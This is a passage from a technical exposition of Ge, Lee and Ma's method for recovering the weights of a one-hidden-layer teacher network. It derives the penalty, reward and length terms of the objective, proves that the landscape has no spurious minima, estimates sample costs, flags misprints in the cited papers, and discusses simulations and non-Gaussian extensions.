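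The load argument also shows that a ratio of 2 between output weights is the exact threshold. Suppose two student vectors share a teacher direction with output weight $a$, and one of them lies exactly on it. The other then incurs a penalty of at least $a$, yet some direction has a load below 1. That direction cannot be empty, because its penalty would then be zero, so some student vector must be spread over it and at least one more direction. At a local minimum, this vector shares none of its directions with other student vectors, since otherwise the point would be a saddle. Its smallest share is at most $\tfrac12$, so the output weight there must be at least $2a$ to keep the penalty from falling below $a$. If all output weights are within a factor of 2 of one another, this is impossible and $P'$ has no spurious minimum.

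### A small reward for choosing one direction

The argument identifies what spurious minima of $P'$ depend on, which is a student vector spread over several teacher directions. Ge and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in their examples. To discourage it, they added the term

$$R(B)=-\mu\sum_i a_i^*\sum_j(b_i^*\cdot b_j)^4,$$

with a small positive constant $\mu$. A fourth power is the square of a share, so this reward favours concentration. Among vectors between $e_3$ and $e_4$ in the counterexample, the sum of squared shares is $\tfrac12$ at $45°$ and 1 on either axis.

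Turning $b_4$ between $e_3$ and $e_4$ does not change $P'$, because no other student vector has a share in either direction. The spurious minimum is therefore part of a flat valley, and even a tiny reward gives the valley a slope. If $b_4$ turns towards $e_3$ until its share in $e_4$ is below one third, the penalty at $e_4$ falls below 1. One of the two vectors on $e_1$ can then move to $e_4$, which ends the overlap.

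The reward could not replace the penalty, because with the reward alone, all the student's vectors could converge to the same teacher vector. Each of the $d$ student vectors could converge to any of the $2d$ points $\pm b_i^*$, which gives $(2d)^d$ local minima. Only $2^d\,d!$ of these (1.5% for $d=6$) have a student vector at every teacher vector, up to sign. If the output weights are unequal, even the global minimum is wrong, because the reward is largest when every student vector is at the teacher vector with the largest output weight.

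This is also why $\mu$ must be small. Suppose two student vectors lie on $b_1^*$ and none lies on another teacher direction. Moving a small share $t$ of one vector to the empty direction lowers $P'$ by $2a_1^*t$, but reduces the reward by about $2\mu a_1^*t$. If $\mu$ is above 1, the loss of reward exceeds the drop in $P'$, so the overlap becomes a spurious minimum created by the reward.

### A penalty on length in place of a constraint

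So far the student's vectors have had length one by assumption. To enforce this, an algorithm would have to rescale them after each step. For a non-orthogonal teacher, the right constraint would also depend on the angles between the teacher's vectors, which one would have to estimate beforehand. Ge and colleagues replaced the constraint with a third term,

$$S(B)=\lambda\sum_j\big(\|b_j\|^2-1\big)^2,$$

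so that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can minimize the objective.

The constant $\lambda$ has to be large for two reasons. First, the reward and this penalty both grow like the fourth power of a vector's length, so if the reward had the larger coefficient, the objective would fall without limit as the vectors grew. Second, if $\lambda$ were too small compared with the output weights, a student vector in a crowded position could lower the objective by shrinking to zero instead of moving to a free direction.

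Unlike an exact constraint, the penalty moves the minima slightly, because the reward pulls each vector to a length a little above 1. Take a student vector of length $r$ on the $i$-th teacher direction, with no other student vector there, and write $\beta_i$ for the coefficient of the reward without $\mu$. The terms that involve $r$ are $-\mu\beta_i r^4+\lambda(r^2-1)^2$, and their minimum is at

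$$r^2=\frac{1}{1-\mu\beta_i/\lambda}.$$

The direction is still exactly right, and the change in length is tiny for the constants that Ge and colleagues suggest. With a ReLU teacher, output weights of 1, $\mu=0.01$ and $\lambda=100$, the length changes by less than one part in a million. Rescaling the vectors to length one after training removes this change.

### Computing the objective from samples

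The length of a student vector can now vary, so the estimates have to hold for vectors of any length. For the fourth power, Ge and colleagues use

$$\varphi_4(v,x)=\tfrac1{24}\big[(v\cdot x)^4-6\|v\|^2(v\cdot x)^2+3\|v\|^4\big].$$

For a unit vector this is $h_4(v\cdot x)/\sqrt{24}$, and the powers of $\|v\|$ make it scale correctly for other lengths. The product of squares follows from the identity

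$$(s+t)^4+(s-t)^4-2s^4-2t^4=12\,s^2t^2.$$

Applying the same combination to $\varphi_4$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}\varphi_{22}(v,w,x)&=\varphi_4(v+w,x)+\varphi_4(v-w,x)-2\varphi_4(v,x)-2\varphi_4(w,x)\\&=\tfrac12(v\cdot x)^2(w\cdot x)^2-\tfrac12\|w\|^2(v\cdot x)^2-\tfrac12\|v\|^2(w\cdot x)^2\\&\quad-2(v\cdot w)(v\cdot x)(w\cdot x)+\tfrac12\|v\|^2\|w\|^2+(v\cdot w)^2.\end{aligned}$$

With $s=\mathrm{sign}(\hat\sigma_4)$, which is $-1$ for the ReLU, the objective in terms of the data is

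$$G(B)=s\,\mathbb E\Big[y\sum_{j\neq k}\varphi_{22}(b_j,b_k,x)\Big]-\mu\,s\,\mathbb E\Big[y\sum_j\varphi_4(b_j,x)\Big]+\lambda\sum_j\big(\|b_j\|^2-1\big)^2,$$

and in terms of the teacher it is

$$\begin{aligned}G(B)&=\sqrt6\,|\hat\sigma_4|\sum_i a_i^*\sum_{j\neq k}(b_i^*\cdot b_j)^2(b_i^*\cdot b_k)^2\\&\quad-\frac{\mu\,|\hat\sigma_4|}{\sqrt{24}}\sum_{i,j}a_i^*(b_i^*\cdot b_j)^4+\lambda\sum_j\big(\|b_j\|^2-1\big)^2.\end{aligned}$$

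The activation function matters only through its fourth Hermite coefficient, which must not be zero. Like the loss built from orders 2 and 4, $G$ does not change when a student vector is reversed, so a neuron pointing in exactly the wrong direction gives the same value as a correct one. A later step determines the signs.

The cross term $2(v\cdot w)(v\cdot x)(w\cdot x)$ in $\varphi_{22}$ has a minus sign here, but Ge and colleagues give it a plus sign in their first definition. Their later derivation has the minus sign, and expanding the combination of $\varphi_4$ terms confirms it. In *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions*, Gao, Makkuva and colleagues (2018) print the same polynomial multiplied by 2, also with the minus sign.

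Code that used the plus sign would fail badly because training would push the student vectors together. For a ReLU teacher with $d$ output weights equal to 1, the wrong sign lowers $G$ by about $1.6\,(d+1)(v\cdot w)^2$ for each ordered pair of unit student vectors $v$ and $w$. At $d=50$, this would lower $G$ by about 81 for two identical student vectors, while the penalty for sharing a teacher direction is only 0.2.

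The other detail is that Ge and colleagues print the constants as $2\sqrt6$ and $1/\sqrt6$, twice the values above. The factor $1/\sqrt{24}$ in $h_4$ leads to $\sqrt6$ and $1/\sqrt{24}$, and the general formula of Gao and colleagues agrees with these smaller values. The difference is harmless because halving both data-dependent terms has the same effect on the minima as doubling $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ only has to be large enough.

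The constants also reduce the reward's coefficient relative to the penalty's to $\mu/12$, so the overlap described above becomes a minimum only when $\mu$ exceeds 12. Ge and colleagues proved that $G$ meets the first two requirements when $\mu$ is at most about 0.01 times the ratio of the smallest output weight to the largest, and $\lambda$ is at least about 100 times the largest output weight.

$G$ meets the third demand but needs far more data than the ordinary squared loss. In their simulation with 50 neurons, Ge and colleagues used 262,144 examples for each gradient step, compared with 256 for the squared loss. A rough calculation for 50 ReLU neurons with output weights of 1 helps explain the difference. The labels average about 20, and the product $y\,\varphi_4(v,x)$ has a standard deviation of about 4, but its mean is only about 0.017 when $v$ is a teacher vector. Shrinking the standard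 error to the size of this mean takes about 60,000 examples. Because $\varphi_4$ has mean zero, subtracting the average label first would leave $G$ unchanged, and it would cut the number of examples by a factor of more than 20.

### Teachers whose vectors are not orthogonal

Suppose next that the teacher's $d$ vectors are linearly independent but not perpendicular. The first two terms of $G$ depend on a student vector $b$ only through its inner products with the teacher's vectors, so we can describe it by the coordinates

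$$z_i=\sqrt{a_i^*}\,(b_i^*\cdot b).$$

In these coordinates, the sharing penalty becomes $\sum_i\frac1{a_i^*}\sum_{j\ne k}z_{ij}^2z_{ik}^2$, where $z_{ij}$ is the $i$-th coordinate of $b_j$. The reward changes in the same way. These are the terms for an orthonormal teacher with output weights $1/a_i^*$. Only the length penalty does not fit, because $\|b\|^2$ is no longer the sum of the $z_i^2$. Ge and colleagues therefore measure length in the teacher's own basis and use

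$$\lambda\sum_j\Big(\sum_i a_i^*(b_i^*\cdot b_j)^2-1\Big)^2.$$

The inner sum is of order 2, so the data give it too. With $\varphi_2(v,x)=(v\cdot x)^2-\|v\|^2$,

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,\varphi_2(v,x)\big]=c\sum_i a_i^*(b_i^*\cdot v)^2,\qquad c=\sqrt2\,\hat\sigma_2,$$

and $c\approx0.399$ for the ReLU. The penalty needs the square of an average, and squaring the value from a single example would add its variance. One avoids this by multiplying values from two independent examples $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$:

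$$\Big(\frac{y\,\varphi_2(b_j,x)}{c}-1\Big)\Big(\frac{y'\,\varphi_2(b_j,x')}{c}-1\Big).$$

The appendix of Ge and colleagues also has misprints here. Its definition of the penalty contains an extra square that their proof does not use, and its sample formula omits the constant $c$ and the $-1$.

The usual way to reduce this problem to the orthonormal one is *whitening*, which involves estimating the matrix $M=\sum_i a_i^*\,b_i^*b_i^{*\top}$, computing a matrix $W$ with $W^\top MW=I$, and working with the orthonormal vectors $\sqrt{a_i^*}\,W^\top b_i^*$. Ge and colleagues showed that their new objective is the orthonormal one after this change of variables. An invertible linear change of variables preserves local minima and strict saddles, so the new objective has no spurious minima either, and using it doesn't require estimating $M$ in advance. The change does affect curvature, however. If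 some of the teacher's vectors are nearly parallel, $M$ has a very small eigenvalue, and the guaranteed downward curvature at saddles shrinks in proportion to it.

The minima no longer consist of the teacher's vectors themselves. At a minimum, each student vector is perpendicular to all the teacher's vectors except one. For example, take the teacher vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ with output weights 1. Ignoring the tiny change in length, the student ends with $(1,-0.75)$ and $(0,1.25)$. One recovers the teacher by inverting the student's matrix and transposing it:

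$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\\0&1.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad (B^{-1})^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

In general, the rows of $(B^{-1})^\top$ are close to the vectors $\sqrt{a_i^*}\,b_i^*$, up to order and sign.

### Fewer neurons than input dimensions

If $m<d$, the teacher's vectors span only a subspace of the input space. Every term of the non-orthogonal objective depends on a student vector only through its inner products with the teacher's vectors, so adding a component perpendicular to this subspace doesn't change the objective. Gradient descent would therefore leave the student vector's random initial perpendicular component unchanged.

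Ge and colleagues remove the components outside the teacher's subspace by adding $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\sum_j\|b_j\|^2$ with a small positive $\delta$ (unrelated to the one in the counterexample). This term has the same formula as weight decay, but its purpose here is to make the solution unique. No other term acts on those components, so it pulls them to zero. It also shifts the minima slightly inside the subspace, so $\delta$ has to be small.

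However, a small $\delta$ requires more precise optimisation. If an algorithm stops when the gradient has length $\varepsilon$, the components outside the subspace can still be as large as $\varepsilon/\delta$, so $\varepsilon$ has to be much smaller than $\delta$. The student's matrix is no longer square in this case, so one recovers the teacher's vectors from its pseudo-inverse instead of its inverse.

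## From the critical points to recovery of the true weights

Each term of $G$ was included to remove particular bad configurations. Ge and colleagues proved that no other bad configurations remain, and that a point that only roughly minimises $G$ is still close to the teacher. A guarantee for training also requires an algorithm that reaches such a point, enough data to run it, and a way to find the output weights and signs that $G$ does not determine.

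### The landscape theorem

Let the teacher's $d$ vectors be orthonormal, and choose coordinates in which they are the axes $e_1,\dots,e_d$. Write $b_{ji}$ for the $i$-th coordinate of the student vector $b_j$. Then $G$ has the form

$$G(B)=\sum_i\alpha_i\sum_{j\ne k}b_{ji}^2\,b_{ki}^2-\mu\sum_i\beta_i\sum_j b_{ji}^4+\lambda\sum_j\big(\|b_j\|^2-1\big)^2.$$

For the network, $\alpha_i=\sqrt6\,|\hat\sigma_4|\,a_i^*$ and $\beta_i=\alpha_i/12$, but the theorem allows any positive $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. Its conditions are

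$$\mu\le0.01\,\frac{\alpha_{\min}}{\beta_{\max}},\qquad \lambda\ge4\max(\alpha_{\max},\,\mu\beta_{\max}).$$

Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest $\alpha_i$ to the smallest, which for the network is the ratio of the largest output weight to the smallest. For a ReLU teacher, the conditions become $\mu\le0.12/\kappa$ and $\lambda\ge0.8\,a^*_{\max}$. They are milder than the $0.01/\kappa$ and $100\,a^*_{\max}$ in the paper's main statement. Under these conditions, Ge and colleagues proved three things:

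1. The local minima are exactly the matrices whose rows are $\pm r_ie_i$, in any order, with $r_i^2=1/(1-\mu\beta_i/\lambda)$. They all have the same value of $G$, so they are all global minima.
2. At every saddle point, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most $-\tau_0$, where $\tau_0=0.01\min\{\mu\beta_{\min}/(\kappa d),\ \mu\beta_{\min}^2/\beta_{\max},\ \lambda\}$.
3. If the gradient at $B$ has length at most $\varepsilon$ and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below $-\tau_0$, then $B$ is within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ of a global minimum.

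The inequality in the second part of the paper's main statement is reversed. As printed, it would allow saddles with no downward curvature. The detailed version that Ge and colleagues prove has the right sign.

### A student vector cannot stay between two directions

The proof starts by holding all the student vectors fixed except one, $x$. The other vectors put a load of $L_i=\sum_k b_{ki}^2$ on direction $i$. Since the penalty counts every pair of vectors twice, $x$ pays a price of $p_i=2\alpha_iL_i$ for each unit of its squared length in that direction. As a function of $x$ alone, $G$ is then a constant plus

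$$h(x)=\sum_i p_ix_i^2-\mu\sum_i\beta_ix_i^4+\lambda\big(\|x\|^2-1\big)^2.$$

Ge and colleagues leave out the factor 2 in the price, which does no harm to the argument.

Suppose that $x$ is a critical point with two nonzero coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. With $\gamma=4\lambda(\|x\|^2-1)$, the zero gradient gives

$$2p_i+\gamma=4\mu\beta_ix_i^2\qquad\text{for } i=1,2.$$

Now turn $x$ slightly in the plane of the two axes, in the direction $v=(-x_2,x_1)/\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$. This direction is perpendicular to $x$, so the length penalty contributes only $\gamma$ to the curvature. The total is

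$$v^\top\nabla^2h\,v=\sum_{i=1,2}\big(2p_i+\gamma-12\mu\beta_ix_i^2\big)v_i^2=-8\mu(\beta_1+\beta_2)\frac{x_1^2x_2^2}{x_1^2+x_2^2}<0.$$

Turning $x$ moves part of its squared length from one direction to the other. The penalty is linear in the amount moved, and the reward makes $h$ strictly concave in it. A strictly concave function on an interval has no interior minimum, so $h$ is smallest when $x$ lies along one of the two axes. Without the reward, $h$ would be linear, and if the penalties on the two directions were equal, it would be flat, as in the valley of the four-dimensional counterexample.

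At a local minimum, every student vector therefore has at most one nonzero coordinate.

### Two student vectors cannot share a direction

A student vector might still be zero, or two might lie on the same axis. In either case, at least one direction $e_k$ has no student vector on it, because there are only as many student vectors as directions. Moving a vector towards $e_k$ does not increase the penalty.

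For a zero vector, the curvature of $h$ along $e_k$ is $-4\lambda$, so the vector can lower $G$ by growing in that direction.

If two vectors of lengths $r\le r'$ lie on $e_l$, take the shorter one. Its zero gradient gives $\gamma=4\mu\beta_lr^2-2p_l$, and $p_l$ is at least $2\alpha_lr'^2$ because of the longer vector. The curvature of $h$ along the empty direction is exactly $\gamma$, and

$$\gamma\le4\mu\beta_lr^2-4\alpha_lr'^2\le-4(\alpha_l-\mu\beta_l)\,r'^2<0.$$

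The term with $\alpha_l$ is the penalty removed when the vector leaves, and the term with $\mu\beta_l$ is the reward lost.

The $d$ student vectors must therefore lie on $d$ different axes. Each vector is then alone on its axis, so its penalty is zero, and the equation $\gamma=4\mu\beta_lr^2$ gives the length in the theorem. A global minimum exists because $G$ grows without limit as the vectors get longer. It must be one of these matrices, and they all have the same value of $G$, so they are all global minima.

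For exact critical points, this argument uses only $\mu\beta_i<\alpha_i$ and $\mu\beta_i<\lambda$. For the network, the first condition is again $\mu<12$, however unequal the output weights are. The theorem's stronger conditions are used to control points that are only approximately critical.

### An example in two dimensions

With two neurons one can list the critical points. Take $\alpha=\beta=(1,1)$, $\mu=0.01$ and $\lambda=4$, which meet the theorem's conditions with nothing to spare. If the student vectors have length one and make angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with $e_1$, then with $c_j=\cos2\theta_j$,

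$$G=1+c_1c_2-\mu\Big(1+\tfrac12c_1^2+\tfrac12c_2^2\Big).$$

The derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ is $-2\sin2\theta_1\,(c_2-\mu c_1)$, and the derivative with respect to $\theta_2$ is the same with the indices swapped. Both are zero only if each vector lies on an axis or both lie halfway between the axes. When the lengths can also vary, the vectors shrink a little wherever they overlap, and there are also some critical points with a zero vector. The table lists the main types of critical points.

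| Student vectors | Lengths | $G$ | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on each axis | 1.00125 | −0.020 | 4.05 |
| Both at 45° to the axes | 0.943 | 0.88 | −3.60 |
| Both on the same axis | 0.895 | 1.59 | −3.17 |
| One zero, the other on an axis | 0 and 1.00125 | 3.99 | −16 |

Only the first row is a minimum. It represents eight points, because there are two ways to assign the vectors to the axes and four choices of sign for each assignment. If two vectors of length one lie on the same axis, the objective is 1.98. Shrinking the vectors lowers it to 1.59, but the objective still falls steeply towards the empty axis.

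### Shallow saddles and approximate minima

The theorem guarantees much less downward curvature than this example has. Here $\tau_0$ is 0.00005, while the shallowest saddle in the table has a curvature of $-3.17$.

Some saddles, however, are shallow. In the four-dimensional counterexample, the spurious minimum of $P'$ becomes a saddle of $G$ only because of the reward. With a ReLU teacher, output weights of 1, 3, 3 and 3, and $\mu=0.01/3$, the rotation formula gives a curvature of about $-0.0007$.

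The length penalty makes such a saddle slow to leave. The penalty has a curvature of about $8\lambda$ along each student vector, so gradient descent is stable only for step sizes below about $1/(4\lambda)$. With $\lambda=100\,a^*_{\max}=300$, a small displacement from this saddle needs nearly two million steps to grow by a factor of $e$. The milder condition allows $\lambda=2.4$, which reduces this to about 14,000 steps. A larger $\mu$ would reduce it further, because the saddle's negative curvature is proportional to $\mu$, and the argument for exact critical points would still hold. But the theorem's bounds for approximate minima do not cover values of $\mu$ above $0.12/\kappa$.

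Those bounds come from repeating the proof with small errors. Suppose that the gradient is small and no eigenvalue is below $-\tau$. The rotation argument then shows only that the square of each vector's second-largest coordinate is at most $\tau/(\mu\beta_{\min})$. Each of the $d$ vectors can therefore have a small component along a direction where no vector has its largest coordinate. This is why $\tau_0$ contains the factor $1/(\kappa d)$. With $\tau=\tau_0$, the squares of the components along such a direction add up to at most $0.01/\kappa$. Even if that direction has the largest $\alpha_i$, its penalty stays far below that of a direction two vectors share, so one of those two can still lower the objective by moving toward it.

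Once each vector has its own direction, Ge and colleagues bound every stray coordinate by $3\varepsilon/\beta_{\min}$. Their last step loses a factor of $\mu$, so as written it gives only $3\varepsilon/(\mu\beta_{\min})$, which is 100 times larger for $\mu=0.01$. The stated bound is still correct for the network. The step discards the difference between the penalty on a vector's own direction and the penalties on directions that other vectors occupy. Keeping this difference gives a bound of $4\varepsilon/\alpha_{\min}$, which is smaller than the stated one because $\alpha_i=12\beta_i$.

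The proof also needs $\varepsilon$ to be at most $0.01\sqrt{\tau_0^3/\beta_{\min}}$, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. This condition greatly affects how much data the guarantee requires.

### Stochastic gradient descent and finite data

Ge and colleagues conclude from the landscape theorem that stochastic gradient descent on $G$, with fresh examples at every step, comes within $\varepsilon$ of a global minimum in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

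This result relies on *Escaping From Saddle Points*, which gives the dependence on $\varepsilon$. With step size $\eta$, its noisy gradient method gets within about $\sqrt\eta$ of a local minimum in roughly $1/\eta^2$ steps, so reaching a distance of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps. The objective is strongly convex near the minimum, so decreasing the step size like $1/t$ from there makes the distance shrink like $1/\sqrt t$. These rates omit factors that are polynomial in the dimension and in the reciprocal of the saddle curvature, and neither paper works them out.

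There is also a small gap in the derivation. The theorem in *Escaping From Saddle Points* assumes that the error of each stochastic gradient is bounded and that the objective's derivatives change at a bounded rate. The gradient of $G$ from a single Gaussian example grows like the fifth power of the input, so its error is unbounded. $G$ grows like the fourth power of the weights, so its derivatives do not change at a bounded rate. Ge and colleagues do not discuss this for the stochastic algorithm, but they deal with both problems in their theorem on finite data sets.

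That theorem concerns the empirical objective $\hat G$, which replaces each expectation in $G$ with an average over $N$ examples. If $N$ exceeds some polynomial in $d$, $\kappa$ and $1/\varepsilon$, with high probability every approximate local minimum of $\hat G$ is close to a global minimum of $G$. One can therefore reuse a single data set throughout training.

The proof shows that the gradients of $\hat G$ and $G$ differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and their Hessians by at most $\tau_0/2$, at all relevant points at once. A point where $\hat G$ has a gradient below $\varepsilon/2$ and no eigenvalue below $-\tau_0/2$ then meets the third part of the landscape theorem for $G$ itself. Two difficulties arise on the way:

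- *Very long student vectors.* The differences between $\hat G$ and $G$ grow with the weights, so no uniform bound holds everywhere. But if the longest vector has length 2 or more, the length penalty dominates, and the gradient of $\hat G$ along that vector is large. Such a point cannot be an approximate minimum, so it is enough to compare $\hat G$ and $G$ where all lengths are below 2.
- *Very large inputs.* Rare examples can have an enormous effect on averages of high-degree polynomials. Ge and colleagues ignore inputs beyond a certain length in the analysis and show that this changes the gradient and the Hessian very little, because long Gaussian inputs are exponentially rare. A general theorem by Mei, Bai and Montanari then covers what remains.

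Ge and colleagues state neither the degree of the polynomial nor its constants, and say they did not try to optimise it. Their conditions still allow a lower estimate of the number of examples needed in a particular case. For a ReLU teacher with 50 neurons, output weights of 1 and $\mu=0.01$, the saddle bound $\tau_0$ is about $3\times10^{-8}$, and the omitted condition requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about $5\times10^{-13}$. The gradient from a single example has a standard deviation well above 1, so averaging it to this accuracy takes more than $10^{24}$ examples. For fixed output weights, the largest allowed $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $d^{-3/2}$, so the number of examples grows at least as fast as $d^3$.

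Training succeeds in practice with far less data than the theorem requires, so the theorem is not a useful guide to how many examples to collect. It does establish that the resources needed grow polynomially in $d$, whereas a search through the $2^dd!$ arrangements of signs and neurons would be exponential.

### Output weights and signs

After training on $G$ and rescaling each vector to length one, the student's vectors match the teacher's up to order, sign and a small error. One recovers the rest from order 1. For any vector $v$,

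$$\mathbb E\big[y\,(v\cdot x)\big]=\tfrac12\sum_i a_i^*\,(b_i^*\cdot v),$$

because the ReLU's first Hermite coefficient is $\tfrac12$. If $v=b_i^*$, twice this average is $a_i^*$, and if $v=-b_i^*$, it is $-a_i^*$. The teacher's output weights are positive, so a negative result means that the vector is reversed. Ge and colleagues therefore compute $2\,y\,(b_i\cdot x)$, average it over the data, take the absolute value as the output weight, and flip $b_i$ if the average was negative.

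This step must come before any regression on the neurons' ReLU outputs, because a reversed vector would give the wrong outputs. The information that keeps neurons anti-aligned under the squared loss is harmless here because the directions are already known.

This step is less accurate than Ge and colleagues state. Their lemma bounds the error in the output weights by $\delta\,a^*_{\max}$ if each recovered vector is within $\delta$ of the true one, and guarantees the right signs whenever $\delta\le1/(2\kappa)$. But a recovered vector can tilt slightly towards all the other teacher vectors at once, and their contributions add up, so the error can be as large as $\sqrt d\,\delta\,a^*_{\max}$.

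For example, take 50 neurons with output weights of 1, and tilt one recovered vector by $\delta=0.2$ away from the sum of the other 49. The estimate of its output weight becomes

$$0.98-7\times0.199\approx-0.41,$$

so the procedure reverses a vector that was nearly correct, although the lemma allows $\delta$ up to 0.5. Requiring $\delta\le1/(2\kappa\sqrt d)$ repairs the lemma. The overall guarantee survives, because a higher accuracy for the vectors adds only another polynomial factor to the cost. Their version for non-orthogonal teachers, which solves for all the output weights together, already includes the square root.

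### What happened in simulations

Ge and colleagues compared three training objectives on the same task, with 50 input dimensions, 50 teacher neurons along the axes, output weights of 1 and no label noise. Each step of stochastic gradient descent used a new batch of examples. The step counts below are read from the plots in the conference version of their paper.

| Training objective | Examples per step | Steps | Total examples | Outcome |
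|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, ReLU student | 256 | 50,000 | 13 million | All five runs stuck |
| Squared loss, activation with orders 2 and 4 | 8,192 | 300,000 | 2.5 billion | Teacher recovered |
| $G$ | 262,144 | 80,000 | 21 billion | Teacher recovered |

In the ReLU runs, the error levelled off after about 10,000 steps. The step size then fell by a factor of 4 every 5,000 steps until it was below $10^{-9}$, so noise in the gradients cannot explain the remaining error. Slow progress near a saddle could look similar, but a spurious minimum is more likely, given the minima that Safran and Shamir certified. All five runs failed, which is also expected at this width. If each neuron ended up reversed with probability 14%, the rate at width 20, a student with 50 neurons would succeed about once in 2,000 runs.

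The conference version adds runs with a sigmoid teacher and student, and these also got stuck. $G$ does not help in this case because the sigmoid minus one half is an odd function, so its fourth Hermite coefficient is zero and the data-dependent terms of $G$ vanish.

With $G$, the distance to the teacher's weights rose and fell several times before it reached zero. In Ge and colleagues' explanation, the student approaches a saddle point, two of its vectors then break their tie, and training moves on to a global minimum. The success also suggests that their code used the correct sign in $\varphi_{22}$ rather than the misprinted one.

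Their measure of recovery contains another apparent misprint. It should report the worse of two results: how well each student vector matches its best teacher vector, and how well each teacher vector matches its best student vector. The printed formula takes the better one, which would give a perfect score even if all 50 student vectors coincided with a single teacher vector. For the activation with orders 2 and 4, the loss provides an independent check, because it fell to its global minimum. For $G$, two student vectors on the same teacher vector would leave the objective about 0.4 above its minimum if $\lambda$ is large.

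These runs test only part of the theory. When all output weights are equal, the sharing penalty has no spurious minima even without the term that rewards choosing one direction, so the runs cannot show whether that term works. A teacher with unequal output weights, such as 1 and 3, would have been a better test. Ge and colleagues also mention that the activation with orders 2 and 4 works for randomly generated teachers, but all the runs they report use perpendicular teacher vectors.

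### Why order 4 needs so much data

The run with $G$ used about 1,600 times as many examples as a ReLU run. Many small steps on small batches average out noise in much the same way as large batches, but the total number of examples is hard to reduce.

A rough calculation for one student vector and one teacher neuron shows why. At a random start, the cosine of the angle between them is about $1/\sqrt d$. The order-$k$ part of the loss pulls the student vector towards the teacher's with a force proportional to the $(k-1)$-th power of this cosine, which is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ at the start. The noise from a single example has constant size in that direction, so detecting the pull takes about $d^{k-1}$ examples. This is $d$ at order 2 and $d^3$ at order 4. For $d=50$, that means about 50 and 125,000 examples.

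Researchers call the lowest order $k\ge1$ with a nonzero Hermite coefficient the *information exponent*. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) notes that for a single neuron with exponent 1 or 2, stochastic gradient descent needs only about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do much better. For higher exponents, the paper reduces the number of examples needed by training on a smoothed version of the loss. The ReLU has exponent 1, so its labels contain a strong signal that can be learned from relatively few examples. The orthonormal version of $G$ discards this order-1 signal, along with the order-2 signal.

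Combining orders greatly reduces the number of samples needed when the teacher has far fewer neurons than input dimensions. The sample counts in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* assume equal output weights and no order-1 term. For the ReLU, subtracting the labels' mean and their best linear fit removes the order-1 term. The ReLU's next order after 2 is 4, so a teacher with $m$ neurons in $d$ dimensions needs about $d\,m^3$ samples with order 2 and $m\,d^3$ without it. For 10 neurons in 1,000 dimensions, that is $10^6$ instead of $10^{10}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. When the teacher has as many neurons as dimensions, as in the simulations, both expressions equal $d^4$, so including order 2 does not reduce the count.

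These counts apply to a different procedure, which trains a student with somewhat more neurons than the teacher. Each student neuron moves independently towards one teacher vector, determined by its starting point, and the extra neurons make it likely that every teacher vector attracts at least one. A final regression fits the output weights.

One can also reduce the number of large-batch steps by using $G$ only to bring the student close to the teacher. At the global minimum of the ReLU loss, the curvature is positive in every direction, so a student that starts near enough to the teacher will converge to it under the ordinary squared loss. After $G$ has separated the neurons and the order-1 averages have fixed their signs, training can switch to the squared loss, which needs much smaller batches.

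## The assumptions behind the guarantee and what is known without them

The recovery guarantee for $G$ assumes Gaussian inputs, positive output weights and linearly independent weight vectors. Some condition on the inputs is unavoidable. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, cite a proof that learning a positive sum of just two ReLUs is NP-hard when the inputs can have any distribution. But the inputs don't have to be Gaussian. If they are, one can drop either condition on the weights, though doing so has drawbacks.

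### Inputs with a known density

In $G$, the Gaussian assumption enters through the fourth-order Hermite polynomial, which isolates order 4 only if the inputs are Gaussian. Gao and colleagues replaced the polynomial with a function computed from the density $p$ of the inputs, the fourth-order *score function* $S_4(x)=\nabla^4p(x)/p(x)$. In one dimension, integrating by parts four times gives

$$\mathbb E[g(x)S_4(x)]=\int g\,p''''\,dx=\int g''''\,p\,dx=\mathbb E[g''''(x)].$$

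Applied to the teacher's labels, the same step gives

$$\mathbb E[y\,S_4(x)]=\sum_i\omega_i\,b_i^{*\otimes4},\qquad \omega_i=a_i^*\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma''''(b_i^*\cdot x)\big].$$

This is again a weighted sum of order-4 tensors, so one can build the same three-term objective from it. For Gaussian inputs, this objective reduces to $G$, up to constants. Gao and colleagues proved that the landscape theorem still holds if all the $\omega_i$ have the same sign. If the density is known, the number of examples needed is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

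For a ReLU teacher, the same-sign condition is stricter than it looks. The second derivative of the ReLU is a spike at zero, so $\omega_i=a_i^*\,p_i''(0)$, where $p_i$ is the density of $b_i^*\cdot x$. A Gaussian density always peaks at zero, which makes every $\omega_i$ negative when the output weights are positive. Now let half of the inputs come from a standard Gaussian centred at a vector $c$ and half from one centred at $-c$. Then

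$$\omega_i=\frac{a_i^*}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(t_i^2-1)\,e^{-t_i^2/2},\qquad t_i=b_i^*\cdot c,$$

which changes sign at $|t_i|=1$. If $c$ has length 2, a neuron along $c$ gets a positive $\omega_i$ and a neuron perpendicular to it gets a negative one. The condition then fails although all output weights are positive.

A bigger problem is that the density is usually unknown. Gao and colleagues estimate $S_4$ by fitting a polynomial of degree $q\ge4$ to the logarithm of the density around each point. With $N$ examples, their bound on the error shrinks like

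$$N^{-(q-3)/(2q+2+d)}.$$

For $q=4$ and $d=50$ the exponent is $-1/60$, so reducing the bound tenfold takes $10^{60}$ times as many examples. A higher degree improves the exponent, but it requires a smoother density and many more coefficients.

Their simulations are weak evidence that the method works. The main one used 50 neurons and Laplace-distributed inputs, whose score function they supplied. Training on the new objective reached the teacher, while training on $G$ or the squared loss got stuck. But they set the reward's constant $\mu$ to 30, and their theorem requires it to be at most 0.01. A reward that large creates spurious minima where student vectors overlap, and the error measure printed in the paper, like that of Ge, Lee and Ma, would not detect them.

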